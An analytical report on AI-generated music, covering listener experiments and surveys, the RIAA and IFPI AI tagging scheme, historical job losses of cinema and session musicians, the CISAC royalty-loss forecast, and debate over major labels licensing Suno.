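The best evidence comes from a German study, *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), in which 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music heard songs from those genres. The study varied whether a human or an AI had made each song and whether the listener knew. People who didn't know slightly preferred the AI-generated songs and were willing to pay about as much for them as for the human-made ones. Figueiredo and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which listeners also generally preferred AI-generated songs to songs by independent artists.

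The German experiment took place in 2024, so its songs came from older generators. The generator can affect ratings a lot. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025), listeners rated instrumental clips from Suno's v3.5 about 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale than clips from Stability AI's Stable Audio 2.0. If later models have kept improving, the preference for AI-generated songs could be stronger now, though nobody seems to have repeated the German experiment with v6.

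### What changes when people know

The cleanest way to measure how believing that music is AI-generated affects listeners is to play everyone the same recording and change only its description. Stammer and colleagues told one group that their clips were AI-generated and another that they were film soundtracks. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, labeled both human and AI compositions as human or AI, regardless of their true origin, and asked listeners whether they had imagined a story. Hedrih (2025), in *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias*, reports on a Singapore study of pop songs that were all AI-generated. In *Liking Without Endorsing*, Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe compared people's expectations of a song with their reactions after hearing it.

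| Experiment | Listeners | Music | Effect of describing it as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stammer and colleagues | 178 | Instrumentals from Suno v3.5 and Stable Audio 2.0 | Liking of 2.88 out of 5, against 3.18 for "soundtracks" |
| Wu and Holmes | 300 | Eight piano pieces, half from the AI composer AIVA | Listeners imagined a story 50% of the time, against 57% |
| Friedrichsen and colleagues, second study | 425 | Electronic dance music | No lower ratings |
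| Friedrichsen and colleagues, third study | 1,248 | Pop and electronic dance music | Less wish to hear the song again, lower willingness to pay |
| Hedrih | Not given | AI-generated pop | Higher ratings for happiness, interest, awe and energy |
| *Liking Without Endorsing* | Not given | AI-generated songs | Similar enjoyment, but less willingness to replay or share |

Listeners usually rate a song slightly lower when they know it is AI-generated. In Stammer's experiment, the description changed ratings by 0.3 points, half as much as the choice of generator did. After the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes to AI and other traits, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The word "soundtrack" may also have made the clips seem better by suggesting a film.

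Genre probably matters too. Friedrichsen and colleagues write in their summary, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), that pop listeners accounted for most of the drop in their third study. The 2026 review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes an older experiment in which crediting classical excerpts to AI made people like them less, but crediting electronic music to AI had no consistent effect. Listeners may already expect electronic music to come from machines. But Stammer and colleagues covered 15 subgenres and found no such difference between them.

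Stammer's experiment had a third group, who knew only that some clips might be AI-generated and had to guess which. They gave an average rating of 2.87, almost exactly the same as the group who knew that every clip was AI-generated. Suspicion alone may therefore lower enjoyment. If so, the spread of AI-generated tracks could hurt human performers whose recordings listeners wrongly suspect.

### What people say they want

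Surveys suggest much more hostility than the experiments do. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports that in September 2025, 44 percent of Americans said AI involvement would make them less interested in music, while 24 percent said it would make them more interested. Interest fell fastest among the youngest people. The gap between the two answers grew from 13 points in May to 20 in November, according to Michigan Public. In a later Luminate survey, reported in Interspace Music's *Luminate Study*, the figures were 38 and 28 percent, but that survey covered only people who already knew about generative AI, so the smaller gap may not mean that opinion has softened.

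People are a little more tolerant of AI-generated instruments than of AI-generated voices. *Competition from AI music, Country Girls Make Do* (Sag, 2025) cites Luminate figures, reported by *The Economist*, showing that a third of Americans accept AI instrumentals, nearly 30 percent accept AI lyrics and over a quarter accept AI vocals. By November 2025, 29 percent were comfortable with AI instrumentals and 30 percent were indifferent, according to *Interest in AI-Assisted Music Declines* (2026), a blog's repost of a *Billboard* article. Most people therefore did not object to AI doing session musicians' work.

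The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) reported that 40 percent of people in Deezer's 2025 survey said they would skip AI-generated songs, but they would first have to recognise them. In the 2026 survey, 74 percent of streaming users didn't think they had any wholly AI-generated music in their playlists, according to Wendel, yet 57 percent of people who had recently joined Deezer did. These are different groups, but if they were alike, at least 31 percent of listeners would have AI-generated tracks in their playlists without knowing it.

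Surveys also ask people to judge AI music in general, and respondents may imagine something worse than what they would hear. Edelblum and Poe found that 88 percent of people preferred human-made music in the abstract, but the preference disappeared within 60 seconds of listening, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026). Prejudice against AI writing persisted after people had read it. The researchers suggest that people react emotionally to music too quickly for their beliefs about who made it to matter as much.

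Even people who enjoyed the songs were 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse them, for instance by sharing them or exploring the artist. Poe's explanation is that "they just don't want to be seen liking it". Such embarrassment could keep a song from spreading, since many people find new music through friends, though it shouldn't stop anyone from playing the song alone.

### Background music and favourite artists

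Nearly all of these experiments use music that listeners don't know. Figueiredo and colleagues excluded anyone who recognised even one of the songs in the four main pairs. This is necessary for a fair test, but it removes one of the main reasons people choose a record, which is that they already love the artist. The experiments therefore show only that an AI-generated song can compete with a song by an artist the listener doesn't know.

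Listener studies are more informative about background music, which people often choose by mood. Some of Stammer's participants wrote that AI-generated music would be fine for studying or relaxing, while others said that an artist's personality or the history behind a song affected how they heard it. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) tested music meant to calm people or lift their mood. Listeners slightly preferred the AI-generated tracks but thought the human ones worked better. Most of those who preferred the calming AI tracks believed a human had made them.

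There is much less evidence from actual listening. Streaming services could compare how AI-generated tracks perform in sleep playlists and among fans of particular artists, but none seems to have published this. AI-generated acts have attracted large audiences, but it is unclear whether those audiences stay. According to *Interest in AI-Assisted Music Declines*, Xania Monet's weekly streams fell from over 7 million to under 3 million. Human performers with one viral hit often lose listeners too, so the drop is weak evidence that people don't become attached to AI-generated acts.

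The fan remixes that Udio and Suno are planning fall between background music and a favourite artist's own recordings, since the listener may love the artist but know that she never sang this version. None of these experiments tested how listeners respond in that situation, though the major labels are counting on such remixes for new revenue.

### The record industry's AI tags

On 10 July 2026 the labels' trade bodies, the RIAA and IFPI, announced two voluntary tags for recordings, with support from independent labels' associations, SAG-AFTRA and the organisation behind the Grammys. Under the definitions in IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026), a track is "AI-Generated" if AI produced all or most of its creative elements, such as the lead vocal or a "key instrumental performance". It is "AI-Assisted" if humans performed the lead vocal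 and primary instruments but AI supplied some other expressive part.

The scheme covers only the recording, not videos, cover art, or AI-written lyrics and melodies. The table applies the definitions to some mixed cases.

| Recording | Likely tag |
|---|---|
| AI voice over a human band | AI-Generated |
| Human singer over an AI-generated band | AI-Generated |
| Human singer and band with AI-generated backing vocals | AI-Assisted |
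| Human performance of a song that AI wrote | None |
| AI-generated demo that musicians record again from scratch | None |
| Human vocal that AI converts into another singer's voice | Unclear |

The last case matters to the majors because it is how Warner made its new Randy Travis song.

IFPI's announcement doesn't specify who must decide which tag applies. Labels or distributors normally send track information to the streaming service, and Spotify's Gustav Söderström says the company is working on letting creators and labels include how they made a song, according to PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?*. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* noted that in July it was unclear whether any service would adopt or require the tags. Some services have since planned similar rules of their own. The Ankler reported that by late August Apple had decided to require providers to identify any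 track in which generative AI created a material part, and Spotify had said it would label AI artists and stop recommending them.

Labelling was still patchy in December. *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) reported that the well-known AI acts Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue had no AI label on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify or YouTube. According to *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026), the leaked report came from a major record label and found unlabelled AI-generated tracks with millions of plays. The missing labels on Deezer are surprising, given the accuracy Deezer claims for its detector, unless the songs were only partly AI-generated.

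### What the tags could change

If the experiments are right, tags would make listeners somewhat less keen on AI-generated tracks but would not make most people reject them. In the earlier example of a $100 million monthly royalty pool, AI-generated tracks earned at most about $450,000 from genuine plays. If tags cut those plays by 20 percent, about the size of the drop in willingness to endorse the tracks, up to $90,000 a month would move to other recordings. If AI-generated tracks took 10 percent of the pool, the same cut would move $2 million a month. These estimates may be too high for background music, since few people look at the screen while they study.

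A tag could have a larger effect through the streaming service's software. Once a track's data identifies it as AI-generated, a service can leave it out of recommendations, pay less for it or let users hide it, even if no listener reads the tag. Warner's contracts that remove wholly AI-generated tracks from the royalty calculation also depend on identifying them.

Under a voluntary scheme, uploaders have a reason to omit a tag that puts off listeners. Listeners may also come to assume that any untagged song is human-made, which would reward people who hide their use of AI. Detectors are less help with recordings that combine human and AI-generated parts, a problem that *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (2026) and several other recent papers address.

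Tags would probably protect lead singers better than session musicians. A producer who replaces the lead singer must use the "AI-Generated" tag, while one who replaces only the backing singers or a string section can use a milder tag. Luminate's figures suggest that many listeners would not mind.

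## What machines have done to paid work for musicians

Most listeners don't seem to mind AI-generated instruments, so session musicians have good reason to worry about losing bookings. Musicians have lost work to machines before. The clearest case is the cinema orchestra, because the musicians' union kept records of how many members had theatre jobs each year. There is much less evidence about how AI affects musicians' work.

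### Cinema musicians after sound film

Silent films usually had live accompaniment. By 1926 about 22,000 musicians worked in American cinemas, a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians' membership, according to *Musicians vs the talkies*, an article from the union's New York branch, Local 802. Sound films came with their own music, so cinema owners no longer needed a band, and they adopted the technology quickly. The number of American cinemas with sound equipment rose from 1,300 at the start of 1929 to 13,128 two years later, out of 21,993 cinemas in the country.

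The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could measure the effect because working union members paid 2 percent of their income into a defence fund. BLS (1931) found that 19,780 theatre musicians paid in 1928–29, 13,860 the next year and 9,795 the year after. About half of the jobs disappeared in two years. The Depression began during this period and may explain part of the fall, but weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Local 802.

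Most of the jobs lost to sound film were at ordinary cinemas, which had employed one to seven musicians each. BLS reported that sound film had no effect on hiring at the grandest cinemas, where orchestras of 50 to 75 players gave a concert and accompanied the show. Cinemas with live variety acts also kept their bands.

Saving on wages gave some cinema owners a strong motive to install sound equipment. It cost $9,000 to $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost nearly $50,000 a year, so a cinema that replaced one could recover its money within four months. Small cinemas had less to save. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, cites a small-theatre pianist who had earned about $40 a week. Firing him would have saved about $2,000 a year, so the equipment would have taken more than four years to pay for itself. The pianist still lost his job, though small cinemas presumably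 bought the equipment mainly because audiences wanted talking pictures.

Sound film also created jobs, but mostly for people other than the musicians it displaced. Many cinemas now needed two licensed projectionists instead of one man and a boy. Membership of the union that represented projectionists and stagehands rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president said projectionists accounted for the whole increase. BLS noted that the new projectionists were not displaced musicians. Songwriters also did well. Fox paid George and Ira Gershwin $100,000 to write for their first sound film.

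Film studios hired musicians, but far too few to replace the lost theatre jobs. *Talkie Victims* (1930), a newspaper report, put the number at 400 in New York and Hollywood. If that is right, there was about one studio job for every 25 theatre jobs that disappeared in those two years. The report's headline referred to 140,000 idle musicians, roughly the union's whole membership, but the union's payment records show that theatres had employed only a fraction of that number.

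The AFM had little bargaining power because cinemas could show sound films without its members. San Francisco musicians sued in 1929 to make cinemas employ live players alongside the new equipment, and lost. The union then spent more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements that portrayed recorded music as a sinister robot, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. Neither effort brought the orchestras back. Projectionists had far more bargaining power because the show couldn't go on without them, according to *Labor Troubles*, another account of the period.

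### The recording ban of 1942–44

By the early 1940s, radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records in places that had once hired bands. James Petrillo, the AFM's president, claimed that recording was ruining the jobs of 60 percent of the union's members (Local 802 AFM's *The silence was deafening*). His figure was a bargaining claim, unlike the earlier BLS count. On 1 August 1942 the union stopped its members from making records, and the ban lasted until 11 November 1944 (University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*).

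The ban cost most members very little because they could still play live, including on the radio, and only the top players earned much from records. One trombonist, quoted by worldhistory.us, called recording "only…the icing on the cake". The labels were under more pressure, especially Capitol. Founded in 1942, it had no old recordings to release and settled early, while Columbia and Victor held out until late 1944, according to *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*.

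The labels eventually agreed to pay a fund a royalty on each record sold, and the fund hired musicians to give free public concerts. More than 600 labels signed, according to Defrancesco. No American union had previously made employers pay into a fund for workers displaced by technology.

Most of the money went to tens of thousands of musicians in the union's small branches, the great majority of whom had other occupations, according to Local 802 AFM's *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016). It didn't go to the people who had played on the records, and much of it may not have gone to people who had lost their livelihoods. After a second strike in 1948, an independent trust replaced the union-run fund, which a new labour law had made illegal. The trust traces the union's later pension, residual and new-use payments to these two strikes (Music Performance Trust Fund, 2022). The AFM is now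 suing Universal and Warner over new-use payments.

The ban may also have unintentionally reduced work for the union's members. Singers did not belong to the AFM, so labels went on recording them, often with a choir in place of a band. Big bands were already struggling because of the war, and the ban probably sped up their decline and the rise of the solo singer. The union had won money from recording without slowing the replacement of live musicians.

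### Drum machines and samplers

Drum machines are a closer precedent for AI music generators, because they replaced players inside the studio. The Linn LM-1, released in 1980, played recordings of real drums, and Prince and other artists soon used it on hit records. Samplers replaced string and horn players in a similar way. Producers and musicians chose to buy these machines, and some session drummers learned to program them and charged for that instead.

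The losses are much harder to count than those in cinemas, because a producer who programs a drum part leaves no record of the drummer she would otherwise have hired. Often there was no drummer to replace, since much of house music and hip-hop came from people who could never have afforded a studio band. *Towards Responsible AI Music* (2025), citing earlier research by Hesmondhalgh and colleagues, notes that automation has historically increased the number of musicians while changing how income is divided among them. This fits the history of drum machines fairly well, but a larger number of musicians does not help a session drummer who no longer gets hired.

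Union bargaining has only partly addressed the effect of machines on musicians' paid work. The American Federation of Musicians' agreement with the labels now sets payments for sampling recordings made under the agreement, but a producer who programs a new drum part from a commercial sound library generally owes session drummers nothing.

### Which kinds of work AI threatens now

AI music generators can do advertising work long before they can perform on stage, so a musician's risk of losing work depends heavily on who hires her. The table gives the most relevant evidence for each kind of work, though all of it is weaker than the union's figures for cinema musicians.

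| Work | How AI could replace it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Session playing | A producer generates the part | Accounts of individual producers; no count of lost sessions |
| Library and advertising music | A client generates the track | Some studios report much smaller budgets |
| Film and game scoring | A cheaper production generates its score | Forecasts |
| Songwriting demos | A songwriter generates the backing | Surveys of AI use, not of lost bookings |
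| Live performance | A venue plays generated music | Royalties for live and background music still rising |

Library music is ready-made music that companies license for videos, shops and advertisements. Clients often want something cheap and unobtrusive, and few care who plays it. CNA's *Singapore music studios feel the squeeze as clients turn to AI-generated content* (2026) reports that some firms in Singapore say project budgets have fallen by up to 60 percent as AI has become more common in music and voiceovers. This is the most direct report of lost income cited here, but the figure is not a measured average. It describes the worst cases, includes voiceovers, and relies on the firms' own view that AI is the cause. Prices were also under pressure before AI generators became good. Meta, for example, has offered its users a free music library since 2017.

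Composers for film, television and games usually receive an upfront fee and broadcast royalties. A producer who generates a score with AI saves the fee, and the musicians who would have recorded the music lose their sessions. PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), the research behind the CISAC forecast, predicted that this would happen mostly in cheaper productions, while producers of expensive ones would still want famous composers. This prediction is plausible but based largely on interviews.

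Work on demos is probably where AI is replacing small jobs with the least notice. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) describes songwriters who record a full demo, have AI produce it with different instruments, then edit the result and add new parts themselves. Some of them would once have hired a guitarist or an arranger, but others would have hired nobody.

Surveys of AI use can't separate musicians who generate music with AI from those who use it only for technical tasks. In late 2025, 87 percent of 1,241 users of LANDR, a company that sells music software, said they had used AI in their production process. A broader 2024 survey of 4,274 members of APRA AMCOS, the Australian and New Zealand authors' society, found 38 percent. Both figures can include people who only removed background noise from a recording. *Dream machine* (2026) claims that professional musicians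 mostly use AI for tasks such as mixing, mastering and audio restoration, and seldom use tools that generate finished tracks. If so, engineers may lose studio work before players do.

Evidence of lost work is weaker for session playing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Music*, Arditi predicts that labels, producers and artists will use AI to eliminate labour from recording. He points to the hit producer Timbaland, who has started using Suno and can make thousands of tracks on a laptop without hiring anybody. This example shows that AI can replace session players, but Arditi doesn't estimate how many sessions have disappeared. The AFM's lawsuit doesn't provide an estimate either, because it concerns payment for recordings that musicians have already made.

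Live performers look safest, because people at a concert have paid to watch somebody play. The grandest cinemas kept their orchestras for much the same reason. Guests in a hotel bar, however, may hardly notice whether the piano music comes from a pianist or a loudspeaker. But bars have been able to use recordings instead of pianists for a century, and AI-generated music changes little except to lower their licence fees.

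### Why AI's effect is hard to isolate

No published study appears to have isolated AI's effect on musicians' income or output. A simple comparison of earnings before and after Suno appeared would not be enough, because advertising budgets, film production and concert attendance have all changed for other reasons. A better design would compare musicians whose work AI can easily replace with others whose work it can't:

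effect of AI = (E₂ − E₁) − (L₂ − L₁)

where E is the average income of the exposed group, L is that of the less exposed group, and 1 and 2 mean before and after AI music generators became widely available. Suppose library composers' average income fell from $40,000 to $30,000 while wedding musicians' income rose from $40,000 to $42,000. The estimated effect would be a loss of $12,000 for each composer.

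The estimate is right only if the two groups' incomes would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That would be hard to defend, because free music libraries were already hurting composers. Musicians also move between kinds of work. If composers who lost library commissions started playing at weddings, they could push down wedding fees, and the comparison would understate the harm.

Lost work is also hard to measure, since many musicians piece together a living from small jobs for different clients. Pension contributions on union sessions might provide a measure, as the AFM's defence fund did in 1931, but they would miss non-union work and would not show why work had been lost. Similarly, Britain had 4,478 unemployed musicians on its official registers in June 1931, but the Minister of Labour told Parliament that she had no information on how far sound film was responsible (Hansard 1931).

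### How CISAC's forecast works

CISAC forecasts that AI will put 24 percent of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028, the most widely quoted estimate of AI's cost to musicians. Complete Music Update's *AI generated music will suck €4 billion a year away* explains that "music creators" here means songwriters, and that recording artists' losses would be additional.

PMP Strategy started with the royalties that collecting societies gather for songwriters and publishers. It divided them by source, projected each source to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist, and estimated the share that AI-generated music would replace. In symbols,

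loss = R₁c₁ + R₂c₂ + … + Rₙcₙ

where R is the projected revenue from each source and c is the share lost to AI. The table shows the main values of c alongside what happened to each source in 2025, as reported by Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*.

| Source of royalties | Share lost by 2028 in the forecast | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 30% | +27.9% |
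| Television and radio | 22% | about −3% |
| Live and background music | 22% | +7.7% |

The forecast total loss is about €4 billion in 2028. If that is 24 percent of revenue, songwriters would collect €12 billion to €13 billion that year, instead of the €16 billion to €17 billion they would have collected without AI. They collected €12.59 billion in 2024, according to CISAC's *Global Collections Report* (2025). Under the forecast, AI would therefore cancel roughly four years of growth, leaving songwriters' collections near their 2024 level rather than a quarter below it.

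The result depends almost entirely on the values of c. PMP Strategy based them on interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts, not on observations of how often AI-generated music had replaced human work. About 50 people took part in the wider study, including creators and people from publishers and technology companies. Their judgement may be good, but collecting societies campaign for payment from AI companies and so have an interest in a high estimate of the loss. If every rate were half as high, the loss would be €2 billion.

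The forecast also assumes that regulation will not change, according to Music Week's *CISAC*. Since the forecast came out, a Munich court has ruled against Suno, publishers have licensed songs to AI companies, and Deezer has stopped recommending AI-generated tracks. Each could reduce songwriters' losses or give them new income.

Other omissions mean the number understates the harm to musicians in general. For music, PMP Strategy counted only the money that passes through collecting societies, so it left out income such as a composer's advance fee for a film score. It also excluded voice cloning. It counted only wholly AI-generated music as competition, so the forecast would not change if a session guitarist lost all her bookings to AI-assisted production.

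So far, AI-generated music seems to be taking less streaming money than PMP Strategy expected. The firm projected that such music would replace human work worth about 5 percent of streaming revenue in 2025 and 18 percent in 2028. On Deezer, it appears to earn less than 1 percent of royalties, though other services may be closer to the forecast.

Songwriters' royalties don't yet show a large loss either, though the 2025 figures overstate growth. Collections for all creative work, including film and literature, rose 11.3 percent to €15.5 billion. But about 52 percent of the increase came from a new CISAC member, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects songwriters' streaming royalties in the United States. Without it, growth would have been about 5.4 percent, compared with more than 6 percent in 2024 and more than 7 percent in 2023.

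That slowdown is not clear evidence of an early AI effect. Under the forecast, AI would do the most damage in digital services, but the other societies' digital music royalties grew by about 12 percent in 2025, even if all of the new member's money counts as digital. That was slightly faster than the 10.8 percent growth in 2024. The weakness in 2025 was in television and radio, which are losing their audiences to streaming regardless of AI.

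A large loss by 2028 is still possible. PMP Strategy expected €4 billion of the €10 billion five-year loss to come in the final year, so losses might look small now even if the forecast is correct. Royalties for 2026 should be a better test, because Deezer received far more AI-generated music that year than in 2025.

### How revenue can rise while session work falls

Worldwide record industry revenue grew in 2025 for the eleventh year in a row (Szczepanski, 2026, *Global Music Report 2026*), and US revenue rose 6.9 percent in the first half of 2026 (Connelly, 2026, *RIAA Reports $6 Billion In Mid-Year Recorded Music Revenue*). However, revenue is a poor measure of how many musicians are getting hired.

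A label's revenue depends mostly on how much people play its recordings, including old ones, and on what they pay to do so. Session musicians' income from fees is roughly

new recordings × hired players per recording × fee per player

Suppose a label makes 1,000 recordings a year and hires four players for each at $500 apiece, for a total of $2 million. If its producers start generating two of the four parts with AI, the players' income from the label falls by half, to $1 million, even if the songs are just as popular and higher subscription prices raise the label's revenue. Hits from the 1980s widen the gap between the label's revenue and what it pays players, since those recordings can earn more every year without anyone booking another session.

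Concert income can also be a misleading measure of how much work musicians have. A star who doubles her ticket prices and sells as many tickets takes in twice as much money with the same band. Growth at the top of the live market may therefore create few jobs, and those jobs may not go to people who have lost studio work. A composer of advertising music can't easily become a touring bassist, and a studio player with young children may not want to spend eight months on the road.

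Cinema attendance rose by 80 percent in the four years to 1930, while cinema musicians lost their jobs. *The Birth of the Talkies* cites one, a 56-year-old who was living off his savings. He knew no other trade, had found a few odd engagements, and was trying without much hope to get temporary work with a local symphony orchestra.

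## Whether label adoption speeds up the replacement of performers

AI music generators would threaten some performers' work even if no major label had ever licensed one. Finding out whether the labels are speeding this up requires comparing the present with what would have happened if they had refused. Nobody can observe that alternative, and people who disagree about the licences often imagine different versions of it.

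The effect of refusing to license would have depended on the labels' lawsuits. If the labels had won, Suno might have had to withdraw its models, and its users would have looked for something else. If they had lost, AI companies could have trained on their recordings for free. If the cases had dragged on, as Universal's and Sony's have, Suno would probably have kept selling its older models with unlimited downloads. Licensing may well be worse for performers than a quick win in court, but it is probably better for them than a defeat.

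### Why licences might speed it up

In February 2026, seven artists and advocates, including the heads of the Music Artists Coalition and the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, published an open letter urging musicians to reject Suno. In the letter, which The Trichordist reprinted as *Say No to Suno*, they wrote that people were using Suno to make 7 million tracks a day and that this music "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists". The 7 million figure overstates the competition. Deezer was then receiving about 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day from all generators, so less than 1 percent of Suno's output could have reached Deezer.

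Complete Music Update's *Suno is a feral pig rampaging through a well tended garden* pointed out that the signatories did not mention that Warner had already licensed Suno. Universal's Lucian Grainge had criticised such deals more directly in a January memo to staff, calling it "a grave disservice" to musicians to validate businesses that promote "the exponential growth of AI slop", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI music, superfans in 2026 memo* (2026). Many in the industry took this as a comment on Warner.

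The critics argue that a licence gives an AI company better training data, removes a plaintiff, reassures investors and makes its music respectable, so more people use generated music in place of hired performers. Respectability also helps AI companies recruit. The day after the letter appeared, Suno hired Jeremy Sirota, who used to run Merlin, the independent labels' licensing body.

In June, 31 groups representing artists, songwriters and managers accused the labels of opting musicians into AI deals by default. "These rights are not yours to sell," said Annabella Coldrick of Britain's Music Managers Forum, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against ‘misuse’*. But the groups also wrote that AI could create new opportunities for music. Ron Gubitz, who runs the Music Artists Coalition and signed the February letter, told Planet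 Money, "We're not anti-AI." Most of these groups object more to the terms of the licences, and to Suno in particular, than to licensing itself.

### Why licences might slow it down

Warner's Robert Kyncl argues that shutting down Suno would only send its users elsewhere. He warned in an August podcast interview that they might choose an "unlicensed, open-source model somewhere in a place that we can't touch", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal*. By licensing Suno, Warner got it to retire its old models, limit downloads and share revenue. Kyncl told shareholders in March that he wanted AI to be "a licensed, additive layer to music, not a dilutive substitute for it", according to the same publication's *Robert Kyncl tells WMG shareholders AI is music's next growth engine*.

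Grainge agrees that trying to suppress a new technology is futile, but Universal insists on closed platforms. The company's Michael Nash said that if users can post AI-generated songs elsewhere, "you're going to compete with the artist on other platforms", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign*. The two companies therefore disagree mainly about downloads.

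Both executives have a financial interest in this argument. Warner earns more as Suno grows, and Music Business Worldwide has heard that Warner also received shares in Suno. Warner also depends less than it once did on new recordings, and therefore on new recording sessions. Kyncl told shareholders that new releases accounted for 27 percent of US music streaming in 2024, down from 45 percent a decade earlier.

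The protections they describe also suit stars best. Kyncl wants AI payments to "drive value to the most iconic artists and catalogs", which would do little for a studio bassist whom listeners can't name. He thinks average music for passive listening is more at risk. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on AI, Spotify*, Grainge accepts that there will be some AI-generated music for sleep but doesn't believe audiences want it to replace most other music.

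### Why the labels might make little difference

Suno was earning about $200 million a year before any major label licensed music to it. According to Complete Music Update, a 2025 investor presentation showed that Suno had spent $32 million on computing and $2,000 on training data. Suno had built a popular product without a licence from the major labels, and not having one had kept its costs down.

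AI companies can also license music from outside the major labels. On 18 November 2026 Sonilo, a start-up founded by former TikTok executives, announced a deal to train on recordings from artists and labels that use the independent distributor Symphonic and opt in. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) reports that Sonilo generates music and sound effects for video. Music for video is close to library music, where the reports of lost income are most direct, and generating it doesn't require famous recordings.

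Independent musicians don't necessarily get better terms than artists on major labels. Under Symphonic's general AI programme, participating musicians receive 80 percent of the net revenue that Symphonic collects, with no guaranteed minimum. They must include everything on their Symphonic account and can't withdraw music from a model that has already trained on it.

Suno also learns from its users' preferences, which a refusal by the majors would not have affected.

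The other alternative is an open model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), open models began generating full songs in 2025, within a year of the commercial products. In March 2026, *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) still found a large gap between open and commercial models. Three open models released since then have come closer to the commercial ones.

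*Shao* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collected 766 votes from people who compared pairs of songs without knowing which system had made each one. *LeVo 2* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 20 music professionals rate 200 songs from each system. *YuE2* (2026) also used expert listeners.

| Open model | Result against Suno v5 | Training music |
|---|---|---|
| Shao, May 2026 | Behind; its rating implies it would win about a third of comparisons | About 1.2 million hours for its audio compressor |
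| LeVo 2, June 2026 | 5.48 out of 10 for overall musicality, against 5.72 | About 500,000 hours |
| YuE2, September 2026 | About even, when YuE2 submitted the best of eight attempts | About 346,000 hours |

These results probably overstate the open models' quality a little, because their developers ran the tests. Suno has also retired v5, and expert listeners still preferred v6 to YuE2. The best open models therefore seem to be about one generation behind Suno. The gap may be smaller for the work session musicians do, since the professionals gave both LeVo 2 and Suno v5 7.10 for the sound quality of the accompaniment.

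YuE2's training collection is equivalent to about 5 million four-minute songs, far fewer than the tens of millions of recordings Suno has admitted using. These totals don't show how much of the music belonged to the majors. If little of it did, developers can manage without the majors; otherwise, the majors' refusal to license was not enough to keep their recordings out.

At least one open model, with no subscription fee or download limit, can produce a full song in under ten seconds on a home gaming computer. This makes Kyncl's warning plausible for professionals and for people who upload songs in bulk, but someone making a birthday song would more likely switch to another website, and there are good ones. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes blind tests in which professional listeners split almost evenly between Suno v5.5 and a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.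 A public leaderboard in the same report put Suno v5.5 somewhat further ahead of Alibaba's model, with Mureka, another commercial generator, in second place.

### How each effect looks on the evidence

A licence can affect how good a model is, how risky it is to run, what it costs, where its songs can be distributed and whether people accept them. The table compares licensing with a continued stalemate in court, the outcome closest to what has happened with Universal, Sony and Suno. "Faster" means faster replacement of performers.

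| Effect of a licence on | Closed platforms | Downloadable services | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model quality | Little change | Little change | Moderate |
| Legal risk and investment | Slightly faster | Slightly faster | Weak |
| Price | Little change | Slower for mass uploads, little change for bookings | Moderate |
| Distribution | Slower | Mixed | Fairly strong for closed platforms, weak for downloadable ones |
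| Public acceptance | Unclear | Unclear | Very weak |

#### Model quality

Suno developed v5.5, which led the leaderboard, before its first models under label partnerships. It then trained v6 on a much narrower selection of commercial recordings, together with user data. Axios reports that Suno describes v6 as higher quality, an improvement that more label music can't explain. But v6 also benefited from what Suno had learned from its unlicensed models, so its quality doesn't show that Warner's catalogue alone would have been enough.

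A label could still provide material that is hard to find online, such as separate recordings of each instrument. A model trained on those might get better at producing a convincing bass part on its own, which a producer needs to do without a bassist. Neither Warner nor Suno appears to have disclosed whether their deal includes such recordings.

On closed platforms, a licence matters more for what the service can offer than for quality. Udio's planned app, for example, could hardly exist without permission to use singers' voices.

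#### Legal risk and investment

Warner's settlement has made Suno only a little safer, because Universal and Sony have since filed a much larger second suit. Chen (2026) reported in November, in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, that companies with rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music had also sued.

Investors seem to have become more confident. They valued Suno at about 12 times its annual revenue in November 2025, the month it signed with Warner, and at 18 times its February revenue the following June. The licence may have contributed to this increase, which was probably smaller than it appears because Suno's revenue had likely grown since February. Suno's 2025 presentation to investors did not mention licensing plans, which suggests that some were willing to risk investing without them.

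Licences could matter more to cautious customers. A film company might avoid a generator while all three majors are suing its owner, then use it in place of a string section once the generator is licensed. This is probably the most plausible way for the labels' deals to reduce work for session musicians. But there seem to be no public figures on how many companies were waiting for a licence, and those that need Universal's and Sony's approval are still waiting.

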